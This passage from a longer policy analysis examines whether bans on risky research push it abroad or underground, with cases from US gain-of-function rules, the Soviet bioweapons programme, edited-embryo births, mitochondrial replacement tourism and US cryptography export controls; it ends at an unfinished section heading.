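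Morse, who worked at the CDC and helped design the original 1996 controls, doubts that the rules explain all of it. The study did not account for the kind of research the money paid for, and experiments on animals in high-security laboratories had become more expensive. Universities had also begun charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) adds that the team could not match the funding to particular papers. A sudden rise in funding might also lower papers per dollar for a few years, since new laboratories cost money long before they produce papers.

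There is little sign that the work moved abroad. Dias and colleagues found that Americans wrote more Ebola papers with foreign scientists after 2002. Joint work on anthrax declined, but only in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. If the controls on handling dangerous strains had caused the decline, it should have appeared mainly in research that used those strains. Co-authorship is an imperfect measure because it would miss any American project that a foreign laboratory took over without an American partner. But the American lead over other countries in anthrax papers also widened sharply in these years, whereas large-scale relocation would have narrowed it.

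The research probably stayed in the United States because the policy let scientists continue if they accepted the controls, and because it came with more money than they could have found elsewhere. Money spent on guards and paperwork also reduces the amount of research without moving any of it abroad. Nobody has separated the effect of the law from that of the funding, so the American experience with anthrax doesn't show what a strict law would do on its own.

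Morse reports that more than one prominent researcher publicly stopped working with select agents rather than comply with the rules, and that some curators may have destroyed their microbe collections. He notes that nobody knows how many collections were lost, or how many would have closed anyway for lack of money.

Hensley also told Grant that other countries had adopted strict laws like the American ones, which made foreign partners reluctant to share viruses. Her example was the Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. His body went to a German research institute, and her laboratory had been trying for nine months to obtain a sample of the virus. But according to Morse, Germany passed no new biosecurity laws after 2001 and relied instead on safety rules dating from 1900. Several other countries introduced controls on dangerous pathogens,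 though it is hard to tell how many were copying the United States and how many were reacting to the same attacks.

### The 2025 order and the projects it stopped

The government has regulated experiments that make pathogens more dangerous only through funding conditions. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, one day before a stricter review system designed under President Biden was due to start. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order told agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern and in countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready.

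The NIH stopped accepting applications for such research two days later. In June the NIH (2025) told scientists to check their own projects, including unfunded collaborations, by the end of the month, and said it would consider no exceptions. This was much stricter than the 2014 pause, when the agency exempted nearly half the projects it had stopped.

About 40 projects have been stopped, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. The group also reports that the NIH's deputy director, in a letter to the White House, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

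Most people who argued about gain-of-function research were not thinking of tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Twelve of the suspended tuberculosis awards fell under the order's category for making a pathogen resistant to treatment or harder to detect. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) complained in July 2025 that the NIH had halted experiments that tuberculosis researchers had performed safely for more than 40 years. If that is right, the order stopped a lot of research without reducing risk much, and the number of suspended projects overstates what it achieved.

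### What the 2026 policy prohibits

In its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026 and released eight days later, the United States Government (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
- weakening the immune response to it or the vaccines against it
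- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". Work that might, but probably would not, produce one of the outcomes can go ahead only after a single independent board reviews it. The board is supposed to answer within 90 days.

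The policy covers every pathogen, whereas the select agent rules depend on a list. A list is easy to follow, but a scientist can sometimes avoid it by working on an unlisted relative of a listed pathogen. The policy's broader definition prevents this but leaves much more to judgement. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying the outcome could range "from too permissive to too restrictive".

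The policy deals with some forms of displacement much more firmly than with others.

| How restricted work might continue | What the policy does about it |
|---|---|
| Under a harmless description, with federal money | Scientists and institutions must sign declarations, and the board may audit up to 25% of the negative ones each year |
| With private money, at a university that has federal grants | The university must report the work to its main federal funder every year |
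| With private money, at a company that has no federal grants | The government "strongly" encourages equivalent oversight |
| With federal money, in a country of concern | Prohibited, as is all other federally funded life sciences research there |
| With federal money, in another foreign country | Risky work needs an assessment of the threat and of local oversight |
| With foreign money, in a foreign laboratory | The government calls for "global cessation" |
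| As a computer model or design | Mostly exempt |

The audits are aimed at relabelling. Very few projects went to review under the framework that followed the 2014 pause, and agencies had little way to find out whether others should have. A negative declaration is a scientist's written statement that a proposal does not involve dangerous gain-of-function research. If the board audits the full 25% of these declarations at random, a scientist who makes one misleading declaration a year for three years has a 58% chance of facing at least one audit. But the policy permits these audits but does not require them, so the real chance may be much lower, and an auditor who reads a proposal may not learn what happens in the laboratory.

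The penalties may have a greater effect. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current grants and all federal life sciences funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can also count against the whole university. A large medical school would risk far more than any single virology project is worth, so its administrators have good reason to refuse borderline work. The article on 虎嗅网 quotes Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, as saying that the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all research related to infectious disease. Whether or not that is the intent, the penalties will probably stop some work that the definition does not cover.

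### Private money and computer models

The government admits in a footnote to the policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations would need a new statute. A working group of federal agencies is to explore the options. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill before Congress in 2025, would not cover all of this research either, because the board it proposes would review only federally funded projects.

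The reporting duty is still a real change from 2014. A professor who moves a prohibited experiment to a private grant can continue in the same building, but the university must tell its federal funder. If universities comply, the government will have a yearly record of how much risky research other funders support. It will treat the reports as confidential business information, so outside researchers may never see the best available data on this kind of displacement. The reports will also not cover companies without federal grants. The government's strongest threat to those companies is that ignoring its advice may count against them if they later apply for funding or contracts.

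The select agent law covers part of this gap. Morse's 2015 list includes dangerous strains of bird flu, the SARS virus and the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, so a company working with any of these would have to register. Tuberculosis is not on the list, so a privately funded tuberculosis experiment at a company with no federal grants would face neither the funding ban nor a licensing requirement. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the law also covers whole synthetic genomes that can produce a listed virus, but not shorter synthetic DNA sequences that may be dangerous.

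Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a foreign organisation or person of concern. A scientist may use federal money to design a new pathogen on a computer, but would need to pass review before making it, and could not make it at all if it met the definition of dangerous research. Computer modelling may be a welcome substitute for laboratory work if it can answer questions that would otherwise require a live virus. But someone who does not seek federal funding could still misuse a published design. The White House is setting up a group to monitor developments that combine biology and artificial intelligence. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects.

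### What is in force in December 2026

The 2025 suspension still applies. In July the NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that flagged projects would stay on hold until agencies issued detailed guidance and set up the review board. Counting from 20 July, the board was due by 18 October and the guidance for institutions by 17 November. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

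The NIH does not appear to have issued its guidance by early December. Its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* web page describes the flagged work as paused until the agency sets its requirements. The ban is official policy, but much of the system for deciding what it covers is not yet working, and scientists whose projects were suspended in mid-2025 have waited about a year and a half.

Some of these projects may resume once the board exists, because the NIH flagged them as *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, which the policy allows after review. Nobody seems to have published an account of what the scientists have done in the meantime, or reported that a suspended project restarted abroad or with private money. As with the 2014 pause, estimating a leakage rate would require following each project. This would be fairly easy because there are about 40 projects, and half of them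 are on one disease.

### Whether the work will go abroad

Before the ban, Giordano and DiEuliis objected that American controls could not bind other nations, and the coronavirus researcher Ralph Baric worried that restrictions would move virology to countries with weaker rules. Since July, most critics have warned instead that the country will be less prepared for the next outbreak. Experts raised this concern in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). Allen Segal of ASM told CIDRAP News the same, but also called the policy a step towards bringing the rest of the world up to American standards.

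The US government's position is that nobody should do this research anywhere. It has stopped paying for it both at home and abroad, and the NIH presents the foreign restrictions as a way to strengthen safeguards worldwide. American scientists therefore cannot get around the ban by sending federal money to a partner overseas. But the ban does not bind foreign governments that pay for their own laboratories. The policy relies on persuading them, and it is too early to tell whether any country will follow.

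Withdrawing American money also removes a way to impose safety conditions, a drawback the policy does not mention. While the NIH was paying for the Wuhan coronavirus work, it could at least attach a safety condition, but a laboratory that continues with its own government's money need not accept one. Even if L is low, *k* could rise, because the remaining foreign experiments would have one less outside check.

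### What happened when the US cut research ties with China

The bar on countries of concern covers all federally funded life sciences research in China, not just work on dangerous pathogens. Its effects will take years to appear in the literature, but the United States put pressure on the same partnerships in 2018. That year, the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to many cases against academics over undisclosed Chinese ties, and the NIH began investigating scientists who had not declared foreign support. By July 2021, the NIH's known investigations involved 214 scientists, 90% of whom were investigated over links to China.

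*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect on researchers in China. It compared about 24,000 who had relied heavily on American co-authors and had no European ones with about 18,000 who had relied heavily on European co-authors and had no American ones. Before 2018 the two groups published at similar rates. Afterwards, the group with American co-authors received about 6% fewer citations a year than the other group and published about 9% fewer papers in leading journals. Its total number of papers fell by only about 1%.

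The researchers replaced their lost American partners with people from other countries, but the new co-authors were less accomplished on average. The most cited researchers lost the most, as did those in fields that Americans dominate. The loss was also larger than the Americans' share of the work. For a paper with four authors, one of them American, losing that person meant an estimated loss of about one whole paper in leading journals, four times the American's one-quarter share.

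Aghion and colleagues roughly estimate that scientists across China would have published 72,000 papers in leading journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. The country's output still grew rapidly. Their estimate depends on statistical adjustments for differences between the two groups, and a similar study by Li and Wang found a considerably smaller effect.

American scientists lost too. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) compared about 35,000 US life scientists who had worked with Chinese institutions with 78,000 who had worked only with other foreign countries. After 2018, the first group published about 2% fewer biomedical papers, and citations to its papers fell by about 10%. Some of the fall in citations may reflect other scientists' reluctance to cite the group rather than worse research. The group did not make up for the lost Chinese partnerships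 by working more with other countries.

Most of these scientists were never under investigation. The effect was just as large at universities with no publicly known case, and in interviews scientists said they avoided new Chinese projects because any mistake in reporting them might bring intense scrutiny. These pressures had already changed what people worked on, and the 2026 policy adds an explicit ban and a five-year penalty. Jia and colleagues also found signs that scientists with Chinese ties had become more likely to leave the United States, although few did.

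These studies concern ordinary science, so they cannot show where gain-of-function research will go. They do suggest that Chinese laboratories cut off from American partners keep publishing almost as many papers, but that those papers have less influence. Fewer citations would not make a dangerous experiment less likely to cause an accident.

China did not clearly gain what the United States lost. Jia and colleagues found that the fields in which American scientists suffered most grew more slowly in both countries than in 48 other countries. If research had simply moved from America to China, those fields should have grown faster in China. But the result would look much the same if some of the work had moved to Europe or elsewhere in Asia, because countries there are in the comparison group.

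## Banned work done in secret or abroad: Soviet biological weapons and edited embryos

Most of the American rules described so far left scientists a legal way to continue, with other funding or a licence. But many governments ban biological weapons and the creation of babies from gene-edited embryos outright. Anyone determined to continue such work must hide it or find a country that allows it. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons industry, while fertility doctors have mostly looked abroad.

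### The American exit and the 1972 convention

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon ended the US programme to develop biological weapons. The United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971–1972 and converted the facilities, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Britain, which had already given up its own programme, proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971.

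The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force since March 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. The British draft would also have banned research and allowed on-site inspections, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. Without them, a laboratory growing anthrax bacteria could say it was working on a vaccine, and nobody had the right to inspect it. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

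### The Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012), the fullest history of the programme, puts the number of scientists, engineers and support staff involved at 65,000.

Soviet weapons work was already secret before the treaty, but the treaty gave officials a stronger reason to disguise it as civilian research. They spread it across the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and a new, nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven plants were ready to start producing thousands of tons of agents within a year if leaders expected a major war with the United States.

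Soviet scientists used the new techniques of molecular genetics to try to make pathogens deadlier, resistant to antibiotics and able to evade vaccines. By 1990 the military had tested 13 agents and ways to deliver them, but its stockpile still consisted of strains without genetic modification.

Western governments badly underestimated the Soviet program. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its main facilities, defected to Britain in October 1989. The Federation of American Scientists, a US research and advocacy group, reports that he described an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. A researcher counting published papers would have had little chance of estimating the program's size accurately, given that agencies with spies and satellites were so far off.

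### The Sverdlovsk deaths

The best clue before Pasechnik's defection was an accident in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, where anthrax killed at least 66 people in April and May 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American officials thought the victims had breathed in spores from a military laboratory in the city.

The matter stayed in dispute for more than a decade. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the US government consulted, at first doubted there had been a laboratory accident. Documents collected by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that he distrusted the intelligence reports, which were mostly secondhand accounts from doctors. An American professor who spoke fluent Russian and was living in Sverdlovsk at the time also reported seeing nothing unusual.

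Meselson was able to investigate after the Soviet Union collapsed. When his team visited in 1992, most of the hospital records had been lost or taken by the KGB, according to a US Office of Justice Programs summary of a book by team member Jeanne Guillemin. Guillemin instead tracked down victims' families and asked them what had happened.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, livestock had died along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. This ruled out bad meat as the main cause, because cases caused by meat would not have been concentrated along a line downwind of the laboratory.

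Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. The laboratory dated from the 1940s, so such an accident could have happened without any treaty. Still, secrecy made it harder for outsiders to learn from the accident or press for better precautions. This is one reason to expect *k*, the relative danger of displaced work, to be high when the work is hidden.

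### The admission in 1992

Even after Pasechnik had told them where to look, Western governments struggled to get an admission. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show he knew about it. The military was also lying to him about it.

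Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, under American pressure, and promised to close it, but he left the officials who had run it in their jobs. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British visitors into its military biological facilities, but by 1996 the talks on how to do this had collapsed. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, and he says nobody knows whether or when the programme fully ended.

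The civilian part opened up much more. Western aid programmes helped convert the institutes, which gave foreigners access to them. More than half of Biopreparat's scientific staff left after 1991, many for laboratories in the West. Leitenberg found that virtually no proliferation seems to have taken place, so the weapons work apparently did not move abroad with them.

### Did the ban make the Soviet programme grow?

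The Soviet programme became the largest that any country has run. If the American exit and the treaty caused its expansion, the leakage rate may have been well above 1, because the Soviet Union would have added more weapons work than the United States gave up. If the programme would have expanded anyway, the leakage rate was about zero, and the treaty failed to restrain one of its signatories.

The timing makes a causal link look plausible, since Soviet leaders approved the expansion two years after the Americans withdrew and in the same year that they accepted the idea of a treaty. They may have seen a chance to get ahead of a rival that had stopped. American deception may also have encouraged them. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American weapons research, and after November 1969 a double agent passed on claims that the United States was secretly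 continuing. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the deception had ended by the middle of that year.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme, quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg concluded, from interviews with former officials and scientists, that it had not influenced the decision to violate the treaty. Both claims could be true if the false reports affected how much anthrax the Soviet Union made but not whether it violated the treaty. The Soviet documents he obtained never mention the deception, but they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971 because they date from 1986 to 1992.

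Much of the evidence suggests that the programme would have grown anyway. The Soviet Union began it in 1928, when no other country had one, so it did not need a foreign threat or withdrawal to start. By the early 1970s, molecular genetics offered new ways to alter pathogens, which would have tempted weapons scientists under any treaty. The programme continued in the early 1990s, after the Cold War ended and Yeltsin promised to abolish it, which suggests that the people who ran it had their own reasons for continuing.

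American research made the Soviet expansion easier, and no ban could reverse this because the published information remained available. Leitenberg finds that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969. A leading scientist from the US wartime programme had published two books that stressed spreading pathogens through the air, and the Defense Department later released technical details of its bomblets.

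The ban probably had more effect on how the Soviet Union disguised the programme than on how large the programme became. Only records of the 1971 decision could settle this.

A treaty could still be worthwhile if it kept other countries from starting programmes, but this is hard to show. The United States and Britain had stopped before anyone signed it, so it was not the reason they stopped. Iraq and South Africa both signed and later ran secret programmes. There is no good estimate of how many other governments would have started one without the treaty.

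Some evidence suggests that the United States did stop its offensive work. After Sverdlovsk, US officials had good reason to believe that the Soviet Union was cheating, and they could easily have used this as an excuse to start again. Yet Soviet intelligence found no offensive programme in the United States between 1971 and 1992, and no defector or accident has revealed one. The lack of inspections weakened the treaty here too, because the United States had no convincing way to show that it had stopped.

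### He Jiankui's edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. He wanted to make them resistant to HIV. Editing an embryo is controversial because the change can reach every cell, including the sperm or eggs, so the child may pass it on. The tool may also cut in the wrong place or change only some of the cells.

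Chinese health regulations had prohibited such pregnancies since 2003, and He's team concealed its work. According to Chinese investigators, the team forged an ethics approval. The fathers carried HIV, which disqualified them from fertility treatment in China, so the team arranged for other people to take their blood tests. He had studied in the United States but returned to China in 2012, before anyone had used CRISPR on human embryos, so he did not move there to escape American rules.

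He did tell several American scientists about the experiment. One, a Nobel laureate who advised He's genetics company, learned of the pregnancy about seven months before the announcement and objected by email. None of them made it public. The scientific community strongly opposed such experiments, but nobody had a clear duty to report one or an obvious place to do so.

He Jiankui meant the secrecy to be temporary, and had hired an American publicist, recorded videos and briefed the Associated Press. But *MIT Technology Review* found his trial in a Chinese registry and published the story first, on the eve of a Hong Kong conference where he was due to speak.

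A Chinese court convicted He of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison, as Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) recounts. The court also fined him three million yuan and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. It confirmed that a third edited baby had been born. Prosecutors had to use a general offence because China had no specific law against implanting an edited embryo. A 2021 amendment to the criminal law made this a crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

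Other countries have tightened their laws too. In July 2026 Japan's parliament passed a law to prevent the birth of gene-edited babies, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). Such laws show that restraint is spreading, though concern about start-ups may have prompted them as much as He's experiment did.

Nobody has announced another birth from an edited embryo since, although the tools have improved and become cheaper. He Jiankui may try again. *The quest to create genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (Stein, 2025) reported that he had gone from "repentant to defiant" since leaving prison and was vowing to resume his work.

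The Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for almost two decades despite having tens of thousands of staff, while He Jiankui's small project became public within weeks of the twins' birth. The Soviet state could take hospital records, keep foreigners out and punish anyone who talked. He had no such powers, and he could become famous for the experiment only if it became public.

Private experiments can stay secret. We know about He Jiankui's experiment because he wanted recognition. A doctor paid by a wealthy couple who wanted privacy would have no reason to publish, and a healthy child with an edited gene looks like any other child.

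### The embryo sent to Mexico

Fertility doctors can also avoid a national ban without hiding their work, by carrying out the forbidden step in another country. The best-known case is mitochondrial replacement. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, have their own DNA, inherited from the mother, and some mutations in it cause fatal diseases. In the procedure, a doctor moves the mother's chromosomes into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, so the child has DNA from three people.

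John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, used this technique for a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to such a disease. *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques, Scientific Tourism, and the Global Politics of Science* (Chan, Palacios‐González and Medina Arellano, 2017) describes how he made five embryos in New York and shipped the only one with a normal set of chromosomes to Mexico. A related clinic in Guadalajara transferred it to the mother, who returned to New York and gave birth to a boy in April 2016.

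Early reports implied that the entire procedure had taken place in Mexico. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017), in *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law*, corrected their own legal analysis when Zhang's team revealed that it had worked on the eggs in New York. Most of the laboratory work was therefore done in the United States, and only the embryo transfer moved to Mexico. That move required little more than a frozen embryo, a flight and a partner clinic, whereas moving a high-containment virus laboratory would be far harder.

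The birth date also helps to identify which rule the team was avoiding. A baby born in April 2016 must have been conceived in mid-2015, when the obstacle was the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) requirement that doctors apply for permission before trying the technique. Congress now attaches a rider to federal spending bills every year that stops the FDA from considering any proposal to start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, but it first did so in December 2015, after the baby was conceived.

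A member of Zhang's team said they had chosen Mexico because it had "no rules". But Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano argued that the procedure broke Mexican health regulations, according to *The need for regulation in the practice of human assisted reproduction*, a review of Mexican fertility law. A country may look permissive to a foreign doctor simply because nobody is enforcing its rules. *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* notes that the clinic's ethics board in Mexico had approved the procedure, but no American board had.

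The FDA did manage to restrain Zhang, who had a business in New York to lose. It refused his request for a clinical trial, and he promised not to repeat the procedure without permission. When he kept advertising it, now to older women who wanted to conceive, the agency told him in August 2017 to stop and said that exporting such embryos also violated its regulations. Genetic Literacy Project's *Three-person IVF as an infertility solution has a long way to go* reports that he took down the website and said he would comply.

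The FDA had no such control over foreign clinics. One in Kyiv later showed a US journalist how it performed the procedure, and its director said he had produced four children this way, according to WHYY's *Clinic claims success in making babies with 3 parents’ DNA*. In July 2026 Nature identified clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas that were advertising the technique to people without mitochondrial disease. An article about the investigation in China's Science and Technology Daily, *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (Liu, 2026), gives a starting price of $7,400 at another Kyiv clinic. By November, the medical news site STAT had found that reproductive tourism businesses routinely offered the procedure, according to a summary by McDonald Kennedy (2026) of the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable gene editing.

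This is probably displacement, but its extent is unknown. Some patients travel from countries that forbid the procedure, while others live near the clinics and might have paid for it regardless of American law. Most of the demand comes from age-related infertility, which is far more common than mitochondrial disease. In the United States, the live birth rate after a first embryo transfer is 26% for women aged 35 to 37 and 8% for those aged 41 or 42, according to Liu.

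It is doubtful whether the clinics can help these women. In one study, six of 25 patients had babies, and in another, only one of 30 did. Both studies were small and neither had a control group, so they cannot show whether the women would have done as well with ordinary IVF. Macintosh (2026) is more hopeful about the research and argues in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility* that the American barriers harm patients.

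Britain licenses the procedure, but only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. Its licensed clinic in Newcastle had reported eight births by July 2025. Families with these diseases therefore have a supervised alternative to going abroad, but the much larger group who want help with infertility do not. Scientists worry that many children born through foreign clinics are not being monitored, and that some side effects may appear only in adulthood. Mice with two kinds of mitochondrial DNA seemed healthy at birth but later developed heart and muscle problems. Even planned monitoring can fail. Zhang's team intended to follow the boy until he was 18, but his parents declined further tests of his mitochondrial DNA unless the tests would benefit him medically.

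### Start-ups that want to edit embryos

In 2025 several American companies revealed plans to edit human embryos. One of them, Lucas Harrington's Preventive, had raised $30 million, the largest known investment in the field, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025). *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025) reported that Preventive had been looking for places that allow embryo editing, with the United Arab Emirates as one possibility, and that its executives had spoken privately of a couple interested in taking part. Preventive denies that it is working towards a baby and says it does only preclinical research, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*.

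Undark reports that co-founders of two of the other companies have discussed working abroad. A co-founder of Bootstrap Bio suggested running trials in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras, though he was talking about gene editing in adults. Max Berry, a co-founder of Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that with enough money "you could probably get this done" in a foreign country within one to two years.

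| Company | Reported interest in going abroad | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | United Arab Emirates, among other places | Active in May 2026; says its research is preclinical |
| Bootstrap Bio | Próspera, Honduras, for trials on adults | No reported embryo trial |
| Nucleostream | A co-founder proposed it in a talk | No reported embryo trial |
| Manhattan Genomics | None reported | Closed in March 2026 |
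| Origin Genomics | Says it will work only in the United States | Testing its technology on cells in New York in September 2026 |

None of these companies has announced a pregnancy. After Manhattan Genomics closed, its co-founder Cathy Tie set up Origin Genomics. She hopes to use state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. Those laws usually require a treatment to have passed an initial safety trial, and the congressional rider prevents embryo editing from getting that far, so the plan looks doubtful. Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that the company is trying to show that its technology's benefits outweigh the risks.

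So far these companies have talked about moving more than they have moved. One reason is that the rider restricts pregnancies, not privately funded laboratory experiments, so they can still do the early research at home. They would need another country only when they had an embryo they wanted to implant, as Zhang did. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, said in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from being ready for patients, but three professional societies for gene and cell therapy thought it would take much more than a decade to understand the risks.

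Patents restrain the companies regardless of national borders. The Broad Institute, which controls important CRISPR patents, forbids licensees to use the technology to make heritable changes in people. This restriction would not stop someone willing to infringe a patent in a country that rarely enforces patents, but a company that hopes to attract investors and sell a treatment worldwide has more to lose by infringing.

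Few couples need embryo editing to avoid passing on a disease. Most can instead have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, which is legal in the United States. A 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year would be to parents whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Berry concluded that the real use of embryo editing is enhancement, such as making children taller or more intelligent. Scientists doubt that editing could raise intelligence much, because so many genes affect it. But the infertility clinics attracted customers with weak evidence, and a company that promised more intelligent children might do the same.

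## US export controls on cryptography

Encryption scrambles a message so that nobody can read it without the right key. For decades, the US government tried to keep the strongest encryption software from leaving the country, although software can cross a border in seconds. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, feared that it would lose valuable intelligence if strong encryption spread.

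The US government tried to prevent the spread of strong encryption in two ways. From the late 1970s it pressured academics to hold back research, with little effect. It also used export law to limit what American companies could sell abroad, and relaxed most of those limits only in 2000. The export limits probably did delay the spread of strong encryption among ordinary users, though major foreign powers already had their own.

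### Pressure on researchers

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without agreeing on a secret key beforehand. They had no access to classified material. Even so, the NSA regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014).

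In July 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the engineering society that published Hellman's papers that it might be breaking arms export law. He gave only his home address, but journalists found that he worked for the NSA. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied trying to suppress the research, and that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but told Hellman that the university could not go to jail for him. That October Hellman presented his students' papers himself, because a tenured professor could better withstand a prosecution, but no prosecution followed.

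The government also tried secrecy orders, which forbid inventors to disclose what is in their own patent applications. George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee received one for an encryption device, with a threat of two years in prison. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress requested, attributes the order to the NSA. Three engineers in Seattle received another for an inexpensive voice scrambler. Both orders caused an outcry, and the government withdrew them in 1978.

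The NSA could also intervene through research grants, because it reviewed applications to the National Science Foundation (NSF). Its reviewers saw no threat in the most important one, because Ron Rivest described his plans only in general terms. He used the grant to help develop RSA, which became the best-known public-key system. When his co-inventor Leonard Adleman applied for a grant, the NSA offered to fund him itself. Adleman protested because he feared that his results would be classified, and the NSF funded him instead. But he had to show the NSF any results that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days before publishing them.

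Inman wanted a law to control cryptographic research but found no support in Congress. He settled for a voluntary scheme in which authors sent their papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time. By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers and found a problem with two, which it resolved with the authors. The NSA could manage the reviews because the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The scheme lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" as people found more and more uses for cryptography.

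These accounts do not suggest that researchers went abroad to escape the NSA, and they had little reason to. The leakage rate is not useful here because the decrease in research at home was close to zero. Some research may have been lost unnoticed, since funding agencies often do not explain why they reject a proposal.

The NSA had more success with technical standards. In the 1970s it pressed IBM to shorten the key of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's standard for sensitive but unclassified data, from 64 bits to 48, and the NSA and IBM compromised on 56. Companies were reluctant to sell products that departed from the national standard, so this compromise probably weakened more products than all the NSA's pressure on professors.

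### The Bernstein case

Export law still gave the government some control over publication. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials told him that the method was a munition and that he would need a licence to publish his academic paper, his source code (the program as programmers write it) and a set of instructions in English. He sued in February 1995.

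A federal appeals court ruled in Bernstein's favour in May 1999. Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, wrote for the majority that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. By requiring a licence before publication, the government was restraining speech in advance, which the US Constitution allows only with strict safeguards. The licensing rules set no firm deadline for a final decision and gave rejected applicants no right to go to court. The government argued that code loses its protection as speech because it also makes a computer do things, but Fletcher rejected this argument.

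The decision did not become a lasting precedent. The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government then loosened the rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, note that this let the government avoid the risk of losing in the Supreme Court.

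### What a 40-bit key meant

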